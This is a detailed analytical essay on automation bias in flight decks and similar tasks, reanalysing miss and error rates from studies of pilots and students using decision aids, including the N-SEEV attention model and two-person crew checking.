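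In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". This is the same result, four pilots against one. If the version of the program had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least four of the five pilots who accepted the amendment in the automatic group about 15% of the time. The result suggests that the automatic recommendation had an effect but doesn't establish it.

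### They looked at other routes first

Most of the pilots who accepted the poor recommendation had considered an alternative, unlike pilots who shut down an engine without checking the gauges. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, so at least three of the four who accepted the recommended eastern route did.

One pilot first compared the recommended route with the original. He then drew a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence along its last third, and rejected it. He took the eastern route instead, but said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western one.

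Layton and colleagues found that several pilots rejected the western route because of a single fault and then fell back on the computer's recommended route without comparing the two as a whole. The researchers therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

However, people can make the same kind of mistake without a recommendation. The one pilot in the drawing group who chose the eastern route planned it one leg at a time, each time picking the point that looked furthest from nearby storms. He never compared his finished route with a western one, and afterwards he too said the western route was better. The automatic recommendation may have worsened the effects of an existing weakness in planning.

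In the first case, most pilots who drew their own route left more room around the storm than the computer did. Drawing it required them to zoom in on the map and choose each leg, which made them notice how close the storm was and consider that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who received a finished route tended to check it on the national map, where it looked fine. Both routes were acceptable in this case, but the difference in attention could matter more when the computer's route is poor.

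The computer also prevented mistakes. In the second case, strong winds made a northern route faster and more economical. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots with the computer's help, 19 went north. In the third case, one pilot without that help flew all the way around the storms to the east instead of through the gap between them, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. A fair comparison has to count these losses as well as the poor recommendations that pilots accepted.

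Pilots with the automatic version distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. Nine out of ten chose the recommended route in the first case, and four out of ten did in the third. The cases differed in other ways too, but if the pilots had simply accepted every recommendation, the two proportions should have been similar.

Choosing a poor route is also easier to correct than making the wrong response to a stall, because pilots can change their plans again as they get closer to the weather. One pilot who chose the western route said that he might have to. The experiment ended when pilots chose a route, so the 40% estimates how often they accept a poor plan and doesn't show how often they would later correct it or fly between the storms.

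### Assistants that act unless the pilot stops them

Newer proposals would give the computer a larger role. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, describe AI assistants that would help crews choose new routes in severe weather, or point a startled solo pilot to the most relevant instruments. They built a prototype for an emergency in which an engine's oil overheats while one of the two pilots is incapacitated.

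The prototype works through the engine checklist by itself. Before each action, it shows the pilot what it is about to do and counts down for five to ten seconds. The pilot can interrupt at any time. Pilots who advised on the design thought that turning off an engine's master switch was too significant to leave entirely to the computer.

The study had four professional pilots try the system in a simulator to find out what information they needed and whether they could use the system comfortably. It did not measure how often pilots would accept a wrong action. The pilots disliked the spoken commentary, mainly because it could mask other important sounds. Their feedback also showed that current procedures leave a mismatch between the pilot's authority and the system's.

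Pilots must act to follow a command display's recommendation, but this assistant carries out its action after a countdown unless the pilot stops it. A count of wrong actions that pilots failed to stop would therefore combine those who agreed with the action, those who were looking elsewhere and those who noticed the problem too late.

An experiment could separate these groups by putting one wrong action in the checklist, such as reducing power on the healthy engine, and recording where pilots looked and when they tried to intervene. Varying the countdown's length would show how many errors came from a lack of time.

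## How often do pilots miss events that no alert announces?

Mosier and colleagues showed airline pilots a false engine-fire message on flights that also included three failures no message announced. The automation loaded the wrong altitude after a new clearance, failed to fly a heading change and loaded a wrong radio frequency. Pilots could have caught all three by comparing the displays with the controller's instructions.

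The miss rate usually quoted for these three failures is about 55%, which is hard to interpret without counts. For example, if 20 pilots had each faced all three failures and missed 33 of the 60 in total, the rate would be 55%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 68%. If each pilot tended to catch either all three or none, the evidence would be closer to 11 misses in 20, and the interval would be 32% to 77%.

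An average over the three failures also doesn't show how often pilots missed each one. An aircraft at the wrong altitude may come into conflict with another. A wrong radio frequency is usually less dangerous, and the pilot will probably discover it when nobody answers. If, to invent some numbers, pilots missed 40% of altitude errors, 50% of heading errors and 75% of frequency errors, the average would be 55%, but an analyst studying altitude errors should use 40%.

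Pilots seem to respond faster to important events. *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010) combined 674 response times to ten kinds of event from earlier experiments. Responses averaged 5.0 seconds for critical events such as engine failures and 14.2 seconds for less critical ones such as autopilot malfunctions. The paper describes the difference as non-significant (p = 0.18), but its test statistic, t = 2.69 with 14 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p of about 0.018. If the difference is real, an experiment that allows ten seconds for a response will record more misses for less critical events, even if the pilots would have noticed them a few seconds later.

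It is less clear that making pilots accountable would help. The link that Mosier and colleagues found between feeling accountable and making fewer errors came from an analysis added after the experiment, and nobody had assigned those pilots to feel accountable. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more often, and catching a failure may make a pilot feel more accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also tested accountability as a remedy, in two groups of participants, and likewise described the result in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable. The experimental comparison in the 1998 study avoids this problem, and it showed no significant effect.

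### Changes the autopilot makes by itself

An autopilot works in modes, such as climbing to a set altitude or holding it, and can switch between them without any action by the pilot. A small display called the flight mode annunciator shows the current mode. A pilot who misses a change may, for example, expect the aircraft to level off while it continues to climb. Missing a mode change is close to an omission error, but the automation did report the change, though inconspicuously.

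Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied where pilots looked in a Boeing 747 simulator. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) cites their study among the evidence that people often fail to notice a change that is unexpected, inconspicuous and away from where they are looking. All three conditions can apply to a mode change. The 2009 paper also mentions an airliner that crashed in the Everglades after its autopilot disconnected unintentionally, as an example of the harm that can follow when a crew misses such an event.

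Gore and colleagues used a computer model of eye movements, explained below, to simulate a pilot flying an approach in a highly automated cockpit. The simulated pilot spent 6% of the time looking at the mode display and 25% at the display of the aircraft's pitch and bank. At two glances a second, 6% is one glance at the mode display about every eight seconds on average. Pilots could plausibly miss brief changes between glances, but the 6% isn't a miss rate, because a pilot can look at a display without registering a change, or notice one from the corner of an eye.

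Relying on an aid may also slow the responses of pilots who do notice a problem. In two experiments that Gore and colleagues combined, pilots took an average of 7.65 seconds to respond to an event when the aid that should have detected it had failed, and 5.05 seconds when they had no aid. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers about 190 metres in the extra 2.6 seconds. The comparison includes 72 responses, but the statistical test treats each experiment as one observation, and a difference this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.71). Gore and colleagues suggest multiplying the unaided response time by 1.5 to represent a failed aid, but this multiplier is a guess based on only two experiments.

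### Pooling the rare events

To get more data on surprises than one experiment can provide, a NASA-sponsored team pooled experiments on off-nominal events (rare events outside normal operation, such as another aircraft on the runway). *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) lists the criteria for including an experiment. The participants had to be pilots who had no training for the event and no hint that it might happen. The event had to be a complete surprise or very infrequent, with a clear beginning and a response that the experimenters could measure, such as a button press or a spoken report.

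The search found more than 80 studies, of which 34 qualified and 26 reported miss rates. The journal article uses 25. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same work, reports 35 qualifying studies. The list in the NASA report is numbered up to 35 but skips 32, which may explain the difference.

These rules exclude some of the failures that matter most with automation, such as slow sensor drift, which has no clear beginning, and faults that make two instruments disagree, which the pilot has to diagnose. The pooled rates therefore apply to events that a pilot could recognize fairly easily after looking in the right place.

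To combine the studies, the researchers divided the total misses by the total opportunities. In their example, one miss in five and 30 misses in 50 become 31 in 55, or 56%. Averaging the two percentages would give 40%, because the study with five opportunities would count as much as the one with 50.

Overall, pilots missed 32% of the events. The counts by location add up to the same rate, 298 misses in 938 opportunities, with a 95% interval of 29% to 35%. That interval treats every opportunity as independent and equally difficult. But some pilots contributed several events, and the studies differed in their displays, tasks and participants, so a new experiment could easily produce a rate well outside the interval.

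### Most of these misses are not omission errors

Strictly speaking, pilots make an omission error only if they miss something that the automation should have reported or handled. Missing the misloaded altitude in the 1998 study qualifies. But many of the pooled events were hazards that pilots have to spot themselves, such as a radio tower near the flight path or an aircraft on the runway. Of the 938 opportunities, 677 (72%) involved something outside the window.

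Missing the same hazard can be an omission error or an ordinary miss, depending on whether the aircraft has a system that warns of it. If a system that warns of vehicles on the runway fails to report a truck, and the pilot misses the truck too, the pilot has made an omission error. Without such a system, it is an ordinary miss. The rates of the two may differ, because a pilot who expects a warning may look less carefully. To estimate how often each occurs, an analyst multiplies the omission error rate by how often the system fails to report a truck, and the ordinary miss rate by how often trucks are on runways.

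Some of the pooled events were warnings, such as a light or a severe-weather message on the instrument panel. A pilot who misses one of these has overlooked an aid that worked. The overall 32% therefore combines automation that gave no alert, ordinary hazards and unnoticed warnings, so it can't be used as the probability of an omission error.

The pool also includes the 1998 study. Wickens and colleagues classify its events as occurring inside the cockpit and not being the pilot's first surprise. A pooled miss rate for such events therefore does not independently confirm the 55%.

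### The first surprise and later ones

Pilots missed the first off-nominal event of an experiment more often than later ones. Gore and colleagues give the following counts, with 95% intervals added here in brackets.

| Location of the event | First event | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 80 of 161, 50% (42% to 58%) | 92 of 406, 23% (19% to 27%) |
| Inside the cockpit | 14 of 34, 41% (25% to 59%) | 89 of 219, 41% (34% to 47%) |
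| Both | 94 of 195, 48% (41% to 55%) | 181 of 625, 29% (25% to 33%) |

Pilots missed the first event much more often than later ones when it was outside the window, but not when it was inside the cockpit. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots expect instrument faults more than obstacles on the runway, so the first fault in a simulator surprises them less. This is plausible, but 34 first events inside the cockpit are too few to establish it. The true rate for these first events could be well above or below the 41% for later ones.

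Much of the contrast for events outside the window may come from the highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route as a path or tunnel for the pilot to steer through. In all ten pooled studies that used one, it was on the instrument panel, so pilots had to look down to follow it. Pilots missed 50 of 91 first events outside the window (55%, interval 44% to 65%) with the display and 19 of 58 (33%, interval 21% to 46%) without it.

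Wickens and colleagues point out that a disproportionate number of the studies of first events used this display. Gore and colleagues' counts allow a rough correction. Across all events outside the window, pilots missed 72 of 159 with the display and 111 of 494 without it. Excluding the first events, they missed 22 of 68 (32%) with the display and 92 of 436 (21%) without it.

| Display | First events outside | Other events outside | Difference |
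|---|---|---|---|
| Highway-in-the-sky | 55% | 32% | 23 points |
| None | 33% | 21% | 12 points |
| Pooled | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

Surprise still seems to matter, but less than the pooled comparison suggests, especially for pilots without the display. For them, 33% is a better estimate than 50% for a first hazard outside the window. The correction is approximate because the middle column includes some events the researchers couldn't classify as first or later.

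Analysts should also avoid the NASA report's formula for adjusting a miss rate for surprise. In an example of how to use its results, the report subtracts 0.12 from the miss rate for an expected event to get the rate for a surprising one. That would make surprising events easier to notice, which contradicts the report's own data.

### A working display can draw attention away

Unlike in the automation failures described earlier, the highway-in-the-sky display was working. It showed pilots where to fly, and they looked outside less, which researchers call attentional tunnelling. The 55% therefore reflects a drawback of using the display, not the probability of an error after it fails.

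A head-up display has a similar effect for a different reason. It projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the windscreen, which lets pilots keep their heads up but can clutter their view. Pilots missed 44 of 121 events outside the window (36%) with a head-up display and 139 of 523 (27%) without one. They missed 46% of events inside the cockpit with the display and 51% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

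An event's location made a difference even when these displays were left out of the comparison. Overall, pilots missed 195 of 677 events outside the window (29%) and 103 of 261 inside the cockpit (39%). The conference paper by Wickens and colleagues gives nearly the opposite miss rates, 55% outside and 19% inside, although its conclusion refers to an advantage for events in the forward view. The 29% and 39% figures are more credible because the journal article and the NASA report both give them, and the NASA report includes the counts. The conference paper also gives the miss rate for first events without the highway display as 26% instead of 33%.

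The effect of flight phase is harder to separate from the effect of where the event appeared. Pilots missed 20% of events while taxiing (50 of 248), 39% during arrival (110 of 281) and 47% in the cruise (56 of 119). Events in the cruise tended to be on the instrument panel, so the higher rate may reflect their location, lower vigilance far from the airport, or both. During departure, four of eight pilots in one study missed the event, a rate of 50% with an interval of 16% to 84%.

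The miss rates for outside hazards may overstate how often pilots miss them in real flight. Gore and colleagues cite earlier work in which pilots in a simulator failed to see intruding aircraft, while pilots in flight appeared to detect traffic earlier. Many of the experiments, particularly those with highway displays, also used a single pilot in a light-aircraft cockpit, and a second pilot might have caught some of the hazards.

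### A wrong message from the controller

In four studies, pilots had to notice a mistake in an instruction from air traffic control. Some pilots received it by voice, some as text over a datalink, and some both ways.

| How the instruction arrived | Mistakes missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Datalink only | 260 of 378 (69%) | 64% to 73% |
| Datalink and voice | 23 of 50 (46%) | 32% to 61% |
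| Voice only | 6 of 18 (33%) | 13% to 59% |

Hooey and colleagues report a miss rate of 38% for datalink and voice together, which matches the 19 misses in 50 given in one part of the NASA report. But the NASA report's two more detailed breakdowns each add up to 23 misses, which gives the 46% above.

In these cases the datalink correctly delivered a message whose content was wrong, so they are not omission errors by the definition used here. A pilot who accepts such a message is much like one who follows a wrong recommendation from a decision aid, except that the controller made the mistake.

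Pilots caught impossible instructions more often than inappropriate ones. When pilots were told by datalink alone to "climb" to an altitude below the aircraft, which is impossible, they missed the error in 107 of 198 cases (54%). When they were told to turn onto an occupied taxiway, which is possible but dangerous, they missed it in 153 of 180 (85%). Gore and colleagues warn that pilots in an experiment tend to go along with the instructions they get, so they may question an odd one less readily than they would at a real airport.

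They interpret the lower miss rates with voice as a sign that speech helps pilots trap mistakes, and suggest that crews read datalink messages aloud. The comparison is suggestive, but the groups came partly from different studies. The results also varied with whether pilots had a map of the route. Among pilots who received both voice and datalink, those with a map missed 3 of 25 mistakes (12%), and those without one missed 20 of 25 (80%). Among pilots with datalink alone, those with a map missed slightly more, 74% against 66%. It is unclear why a map would help so much with voice and not at all without it, and differences between the experiments could also account for the pattern.

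The missed instructions total 289 in 446 opportunities, or 65%, about twice the overall miss rate of 32%. Most of them seem not to be counted in that overall rate, which includes only 298 misses of all kinds. If none of them is counted, adding them would raise the overall rate to 42%. The average miss rate for unexpected events therefore depends heavily on which events researchers pool.

### Predicting where pilots will look

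The team also used N-SEEV, a computer model of eye movements, to estimate miss rates for cockpits that nobody had tested. The N stands for noticing, and the other letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value, which determine where the simulated pilot looks.

An analyst first divides the view into areas, 15 in this case, such as the navigation display and the outside world. Each area receives one rating for how often its information changes, which represents expectancy, and another for the importance of the tasks it supports, which represents value. The simulated eye starts on one area. The model then calculates how attractive each area is as the next place to look:

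attractiveness = salience + expectancy + value − effort

Salience is how much the area stands out, and effort increases with the distance the eyes have to move. An area with a higher score is more likely, but not certain, to get the next glance. For example, if staying put and moving to the only other area both score 2, each has a 50% probability. Repeating this step produces a sequence of glances that favours important, busy displays but occasionally reaches the others.

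The researchers then introduce an event, such as a light that comes on or an object on the runway. The model calculates how conspicuous the event is by comparing images from before and after the change, then counts the glances until the eye reaches it. The researchers count the event as missed if the eye has not reached it after 15 glances, which take 7.5 seconds at two glances a second. They run the simulation 1,000 times, and the predicted miss rate is the proportion of runs that end in a miss.

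A simplified version shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose every glance has the same probability, q, of landing on the event. The probability of a miss after 15 glances is then (1 − q)¹⁵, which is 39% if q is 6.1%. Allowing 20 glances, or ten seconds, reduces it to 28%, even though the pilot behaves the same way.

Gore and colleagues call the 7.5-second limit "somewhat arbitrary". It reasonably represents an urgent event, but a real pilot doesn't stop looking after 7.5 seconds. Wickens and colleagues examined accident reports and found that pilots had eventually detected the unusual event in nearly all the relevant cases. A predicted miss therefore means that the pilot would not notice the event within the limit, and noticing within that time may or may not be soon enough to prevent an accident.

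### How well the model fits

The researchers compared the model with three contrasts from the pooled experiments. They set expectancy to zero for events that pilots did not expect at all and to 0.2 for later, less surprising events. They represented the highway display by increasing the expectancy and value of the display that contained it. This raised the share of time the simulated pilot spent looking at that display from 21% to 35% and lowered the share spent looking outside from 20% to 10%.

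| Condition | Predicted misses | Observed misses |
|---|---|---|
| First event outside | 39% | 50% |
| Later event outside | 29% | 23% |
| Later event inside the cockpit | 48% | 41% |
| First event outside, highway display | 41% | 55% |
| First event outside, no highway display | 28% | 33% |

The model predicted the direction of all three effects. It predicted a difference of 19 percentage points between later events inside and outside the cockpit, close to the 18 observed. It underestimated the effect of surprise, predicting a difference of 10 points when 27 were observed. Wickens and colleagues attribute the underestimate partly to the excess of highway displays among the first events, which is consistent with the rough correction above.

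They report a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and observed rates in six conditions. But one condition, a later event outside the window, appears in two of the contrasts and so is counted twice. Counting it once leaves the five conditions in the table and lowers the correlation to about 0.67. With only five points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a fifth of the time.

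The researchers also chose some of the model's settings partly to fit these data, so the comparison is not a pure test of prediction. They tried an expectancy of 0.1 for the less surprising events, but kept 0.2 because it fitted better. They chose the 15-glance limit because it had worked best in an earlier experiment on simulated mode changes and also gave the best correlation here. They had fitted most of the other settings to separate studies of eye movements, though. A stronger test would fix every setting in advance and predict the miss rates in a new experiment.

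Another weakness, which Wickens and colleagues acknowledge, is that they selected the three contrasts because the pooled data showed large, reliable differences. These contrasts give the model clear effects to predict, but don't test whether it would predict a difference where there is none. The NASA data could provide such a test, since pilots missed first and later events inside the cockpit equally often.

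Some of the model's predictions are for situations without comparable pilot data. In one, a pilot flying alone is responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft, monitors them on a cockpit display and also has to deal with an engine failure. The model predicts that this pilot would miss 83% of unexpected events outside the window. It also predicts that pilots would miss a dull indication appearing on a main flight display 22% of the time, and one disappearing 60% of the time.

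If the second prediction is right, designers should not rely on a light going out to tell pilots that the automation has disconnected. Researchers could test the prediction fairly easily by having an aid switch itself off in a simulator, with a light going out for half the pilots and a light coming on for the other half.

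## How many of these errors would people make without the automation?

All the airline pilots in the 1998 simulation flew with automation, and they missed about 55% of the unannounced failures. Some of them might also have overlooked a wrong altitude in an older cockpit, but the experiment had no unaided group for comparison. The best evidence comes from Skitka's simulated flight task, in which half of the 80 undergraduates had no monitoring aid. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the comparison, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the average results per student.

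| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| False directives obeyed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | none to obey |
| Correct responses when the aid was right | 83.0 of 88 (94%) | 71.9 of 88 (82%) |
| Total score | 88.7 of 100 | 83.7 of 100 |

The published statistics fit groups of 39 students with the aid and 40 without it. The first row therefore probably represents 95 misses in 234 opportunities with the aid and 7 in 240 without it. At the unaided rate, the aided group would have made only about one-fourteenth as many misses.

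Chance variation has little effect on this result. The 95% interval for the unaided rate is about 1% to 6%. The interval for the aided rate, which allows for differences between students, is about 29% to 52%. Even if the true rates were 6% and 29%, the aid would account for nearly four-fifths of the misses made with it.

Skitka's discussion of the results and the report's abstract instead give the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%, which would mean they missed 35%. But an average of 2.44 misses implies an accuracy of 59%, and Aviation Today, describing the journal article, gives the miss rate as 41%. The statistical test in the NASA report also fits 2.44 misses, not the 2.1 that 65% accuracy would imply. The 65% is probably the commission error rate, copied into the wrong sentence.

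### Why unaided students missed so little

The task made unaided monitoring easy. All the instruments were on one 14-inch screen, and an event came up every 40 seconds on average, so students without the aid had a constant reason to keep looking. Students with the aid had much less reason to look, because it failed to announce an event only about once every 11 minutes.

The aid may therefore have caused misses just by making unannounced events rare. People tend to look less often for things that seldom happen, and they might also have looked less often if a human assistant had announced most of the events. An experiment with such an assistant would show how much of the effect is specific to computers.

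The scoring also kept the baseline low. Pressing the wrong button on the six silent events counted as noticing them, but on the 88 events where the aid was right, only the correct response counted, and unaided students failed to give it 18% of the time. A smaller share of the silent events also involved a single gauge (two of the six, compared with about 52 of the 88). If single-gauge events were the easiest to overlook, unaided students would have missed more than 3% of events over the whole task.

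Students with the aid don't seem to have used the attention it saved them for the rest of the task. They tracked the target no better than students without the aid, as far as the test could detect. Both groups rated the task equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard.

### Fewer errors overall

Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 5.0 more correct responses than students without it. They gave 11.2 more on the events where the aid was right, 2.3 fewer where it was silent and 3.9 fewer where it gave false directives. Skitka and colleagues' summary that participants without automation outperformed those with it on a monitoring task fits the silent events, but not the total.

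That sum slightly favours the unaided group. The published totals add up only if its members received full marks for the six events with false directives, where they had no directive to obey. If they had handled those six events no better than the other 88, the aid's advantage would have been about six events.

This calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. The aid prevented about 11.2 errors and caused 6.2, so it would have done more harm than good if an error after an aid failure were more than 1.8 times as harmful as one the aid prevented. The aid failed on 12% of events. With the same error rates, it would have caused as many errors as it prevented if it had failed on about 20%. If it had failed on only one event in 1,000, an error after a failure would have had to be about 250 times as harmful to cancel the benefit.

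### Some students obeyed nearly everything

Skitka published the distribution of commission errors as percentages, which the table below converts to numbers of students. The last column shows the numbers expected by chance if every student had the same 65% probability of obeying each directive.

| False directives obeyed | Students | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
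| 2 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 9 | 3.0 |

The variance of the students' scores is about 2.97. If the students were all alike, it would be the binomial value, 6 × 0.654 × 0.346, or 1.36. The observed variance is about 2.2 times as large, and dividing the 234 opportunities by this ratio gives the equivalent of roughly 110 independent ones.

The same result can be written as a formula that is useful for planning experiments. With N people, m events each and a correlation ρ between any two responses by the same person, the effective number of observations is

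N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this experiment, ρ is about 0.24. Giving each student 12 false directives instead of six would have raised the effective number of independent observations only from about 107 to 130, while doubling the number of students would have raised it to about 214. With 39 students, the effective number could not have exceeded about 165, however many events each student faced.

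Clustering also matters when an aid can fail twice on the same flight. For two of the six directives picked at random, a student who obeyed one had a 73% chance of obeying the other, compared with 51% for a student who rejected one. The probability of obeying both was 48%. Squaring the overall obedience rate of 65% gives 43%, which is too low because it treats the two decisions as independent.

Misses of unannounced events seem to cluster even more. The published variance implies that the aided students' scores varied about two and a half to three times as much as they would by chance.

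It is hard to predict who will make these errors. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for the monitoring, made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). Skitka's table also seems to show that students who thought the aid most reliable made the most errors, although her text says they made the fewest. The more times students thought the aid had failed, the fewer errors they made (correlations of −0.28 to −0.44). Distrust may have reduced their errors, or students who checked the gauges may have noticed more of the aid's failures.

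Personality questionnaires were of little use in predicting who would prefer the computer. In each of the three written-scenario studies, one trait correlated weakly (about 0.26) with preferring the computer, but it was a different trait each time. With around ten traits tested per study, these correlations could easily be due to chance. Parasuraman and Riley, who reviewed research on how people use automation, also thought that large individual differences made its use hard to predict.

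### A baseline for wrong advice

The unaided students received no false directives, but people can still take the same wrong action unprompted. When an aid reports a fault that doesn't exist, people without the aid would almost never make the same error, since pilots don't shut down healthy engines for no reason. The comparison is more informative when the fault is real and the aid misdiagnoses it, because an unaided operator has to diagnose it too and may also get it wrong.

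Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, made that comparison with 56 engineering students who supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. Fourteen diagnosed its faults by themselves. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For some of them, the aid also listed the necessary actions, and for others the aid carried out those actions once the student approved. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave its first wrong one.

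Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis (43%, interval 28% to 59%). Of the 14 without it, one failed to diagnose the same fault correctly (7%, interval 0.2% to 34%). If the aid had made no difference, random assignment would have put at most one of the 19 failures in the unaided group about 1.3% of the time. The aid probably caused most of the errors, though 14 people are too few to estimate the unaided error rate precisely.

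The error rate did not differ significantly between the versions of the aid. Six of 14 students accepted the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed, seven of 14 when it also recommended actions, and five of 14 when it could carry them out.

### People can look at a reading and not take it in

Skitka concluded from her written scenarios that people who make commission errors have usually failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and discounting them. In the life-support experiment, each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the computer could record which ones each student opened. But of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They had spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down.

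In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, then asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

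Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. This resembles the phantom memory of the airline pilots who recalled other signs of an engine fire. The students answered almost immediately, so their memories had less time to change, but they too had already decided. Poor memory in general probably doesn't explain these errors, since only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall what they had checked.

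Skitka therefore seems to have been right that people rarely weigh the contradicting evidence and dismiss it, although with one case in 11, the true share could be as high as 41%. But many of the students who went wrong had looked at the instruments, so reminding operators to check them may do little for those who look without registering what the instruments show.

### What students can show about pilots

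Skitka's students had two five-minute practice flights and took part for course credit. Pilots have far more training and more to lose, so they might check more carefully. But they may also trust their automation more after years without a failure. Seeing automation fail can make a large difference. In the second life-support experiment, nine of 44 students (20%) accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, compared with two of 44 (5%) when they had already seen one.

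The airline pilots in the 1998 study had higher error rates than the students. Their rates were about 55% for unannounced failures and nearly 100% for the false fire message, compared with the students' 41% and 65%. The events were too different to compare directly, but nothing in these rates suggests that expertise prevents the errors.

The 3% baseline is much less likely to carry over. Schutte had 60 people who were not pilots fly the last five minutes of a landing with full, partial or no automation. Of the 60, 42 (70%) missed the first runway incursion, when something was on the runway that should not have been there. People with partial automation detected it significantly more often than those with full automation or none. Unaided people can therefore do badly at detecting an event like this, and some automation may help. Pilots without an icing aid also stalled on 30% of their approaches.

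An analyst therefore can't subtract 3% from the pilots' 55% and attribute the rest to automation. That comparison requires the same failures with and without automation, and some have no exact manual equivalent. In the 1998 flights, the computer loaded the wrong altitude. Without the computer, pilots would have set the altitude themselves, so the relevant baseline would be how often they set it wrongly and didn't notice.

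## Does a second crew member catch the error?

Most of the error rates so far come from people working alone, but an airliner has two pilots, and each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. If two people each miss 31% of events, and their misses are independent, both would miss about 10% of events (0.31²).

Independence means that one person's miss makes the other's no more likely. Without that assumption, the calculation is

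P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

If the second person misses everything the first misses, the last factor is 1 and the crew does no better than one person. Swain and Guttmann's handbook for the nuclear industry gives a formula for this factor at each of five levels of dependence. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formulas to a miss rate of 31%.

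| Dependence | Formula for the second person's miss | Second misses, given that the first has | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 31% | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 34% | 11% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 41% | 13% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 66% | 20% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 31% |

The analyst has to judge which level applies, and that choice can change the answer by a factor of three. An experiment comparing pairs with individuals can help the analyst choose.

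### Forty-eight pairs and 48 students alone

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs. They all did the simulated flight task described earlier, again with six events the automation failed to report and six false directives.

In each pair, one student was randomly chosen as the pilot and the other as the co-pilot. The pilot steered with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. Both had to monitor the instruments, but the co-pilot was also given 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

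Pairs and individuals together averaged 1.85 omission errors out of six (31%) and 3.25 commission errors out of six (54%). Neither average differed significantly between pairs and individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no significant difference either. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the usual instructions, but did not reduce omission errors.

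Skitka (2000) concluded in *Automation bias and errors* that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. The test doesn't support a claim that strong, because an experiment of this size could miss a small difference.

### How much help could the experiment have missed?

If individuals made errors at the average rates of 31% and 54%, independence would predict about 10% and 29% for pairs. But those averages include the pairs. If pairs had done much better, individuals must have done worse than average. With equal numbers of each, the individual rate p under independence has to satisfy

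(p + p²) / 2 = 0.31

which gives about 43% for individuals and 19% for pairs. The same calculation for commission errors gives 65% and 43%.

With 48 scores in each group and published standard deviations of 1.81 omission errors and 1.88 commission errors, the gap between groups had to reach about 0.74 omission errors or 0.77 commission errors to be significant. The table compares the largest gap that would not have been significant with the gap expected if crew members erred independently.

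| | Omission errors, alone | Omission errors, pairs | Commission errors, alone | Commission errors, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person no help | 31% | 31% | 54% | 54% |
| Largest gap short of significance | 37% | 25% | 61% | 48% |
| Independent checks | 43% | 19% | 65% | 43% |

If the students had checked independently and equally well, the experiment would have found no significant difference only about 2% of the time for omission errors and 6% for commission errors. The lack of a significant difference is therefore fairly strong evidence against using p² for pairs like these.

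The experiment is much weaker evidence that the second student was useless. If co-pilots caught a quarter of the events that their pilots would have missed, an experiment of this size would fail to detect that benefit about 70% of the time. Even if individuals had missed 37% of events and pairs 25%, a reduction of a third, the difference could have fallen just short of statistical significance. The second student would then have missed about 67% of what the first missed, which is close to the handbook's "high" dependence.

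A rough comparison with the earlier experiment, in which students worked alone, gives mixed results. Those students made an average of 3.92 commission errors. In the later experiment, pairs and individuals with the usual instructions together averaged 3.84, whereas independent checking by the pairs should have lowered the average to about 3.2. This suggests that a second person helped little. For omission errors, the students in the earlier experiment averaged 2.44. Independent checking should have lowered the combined average in the later experiment to about 1.7, which is close to the 1.85 observed. The direct comparison within one experiment deserves more weight, although Skitka recruited students "either singly or in pairs" and doesn't report randomly assigning them to work alone or with a partner.

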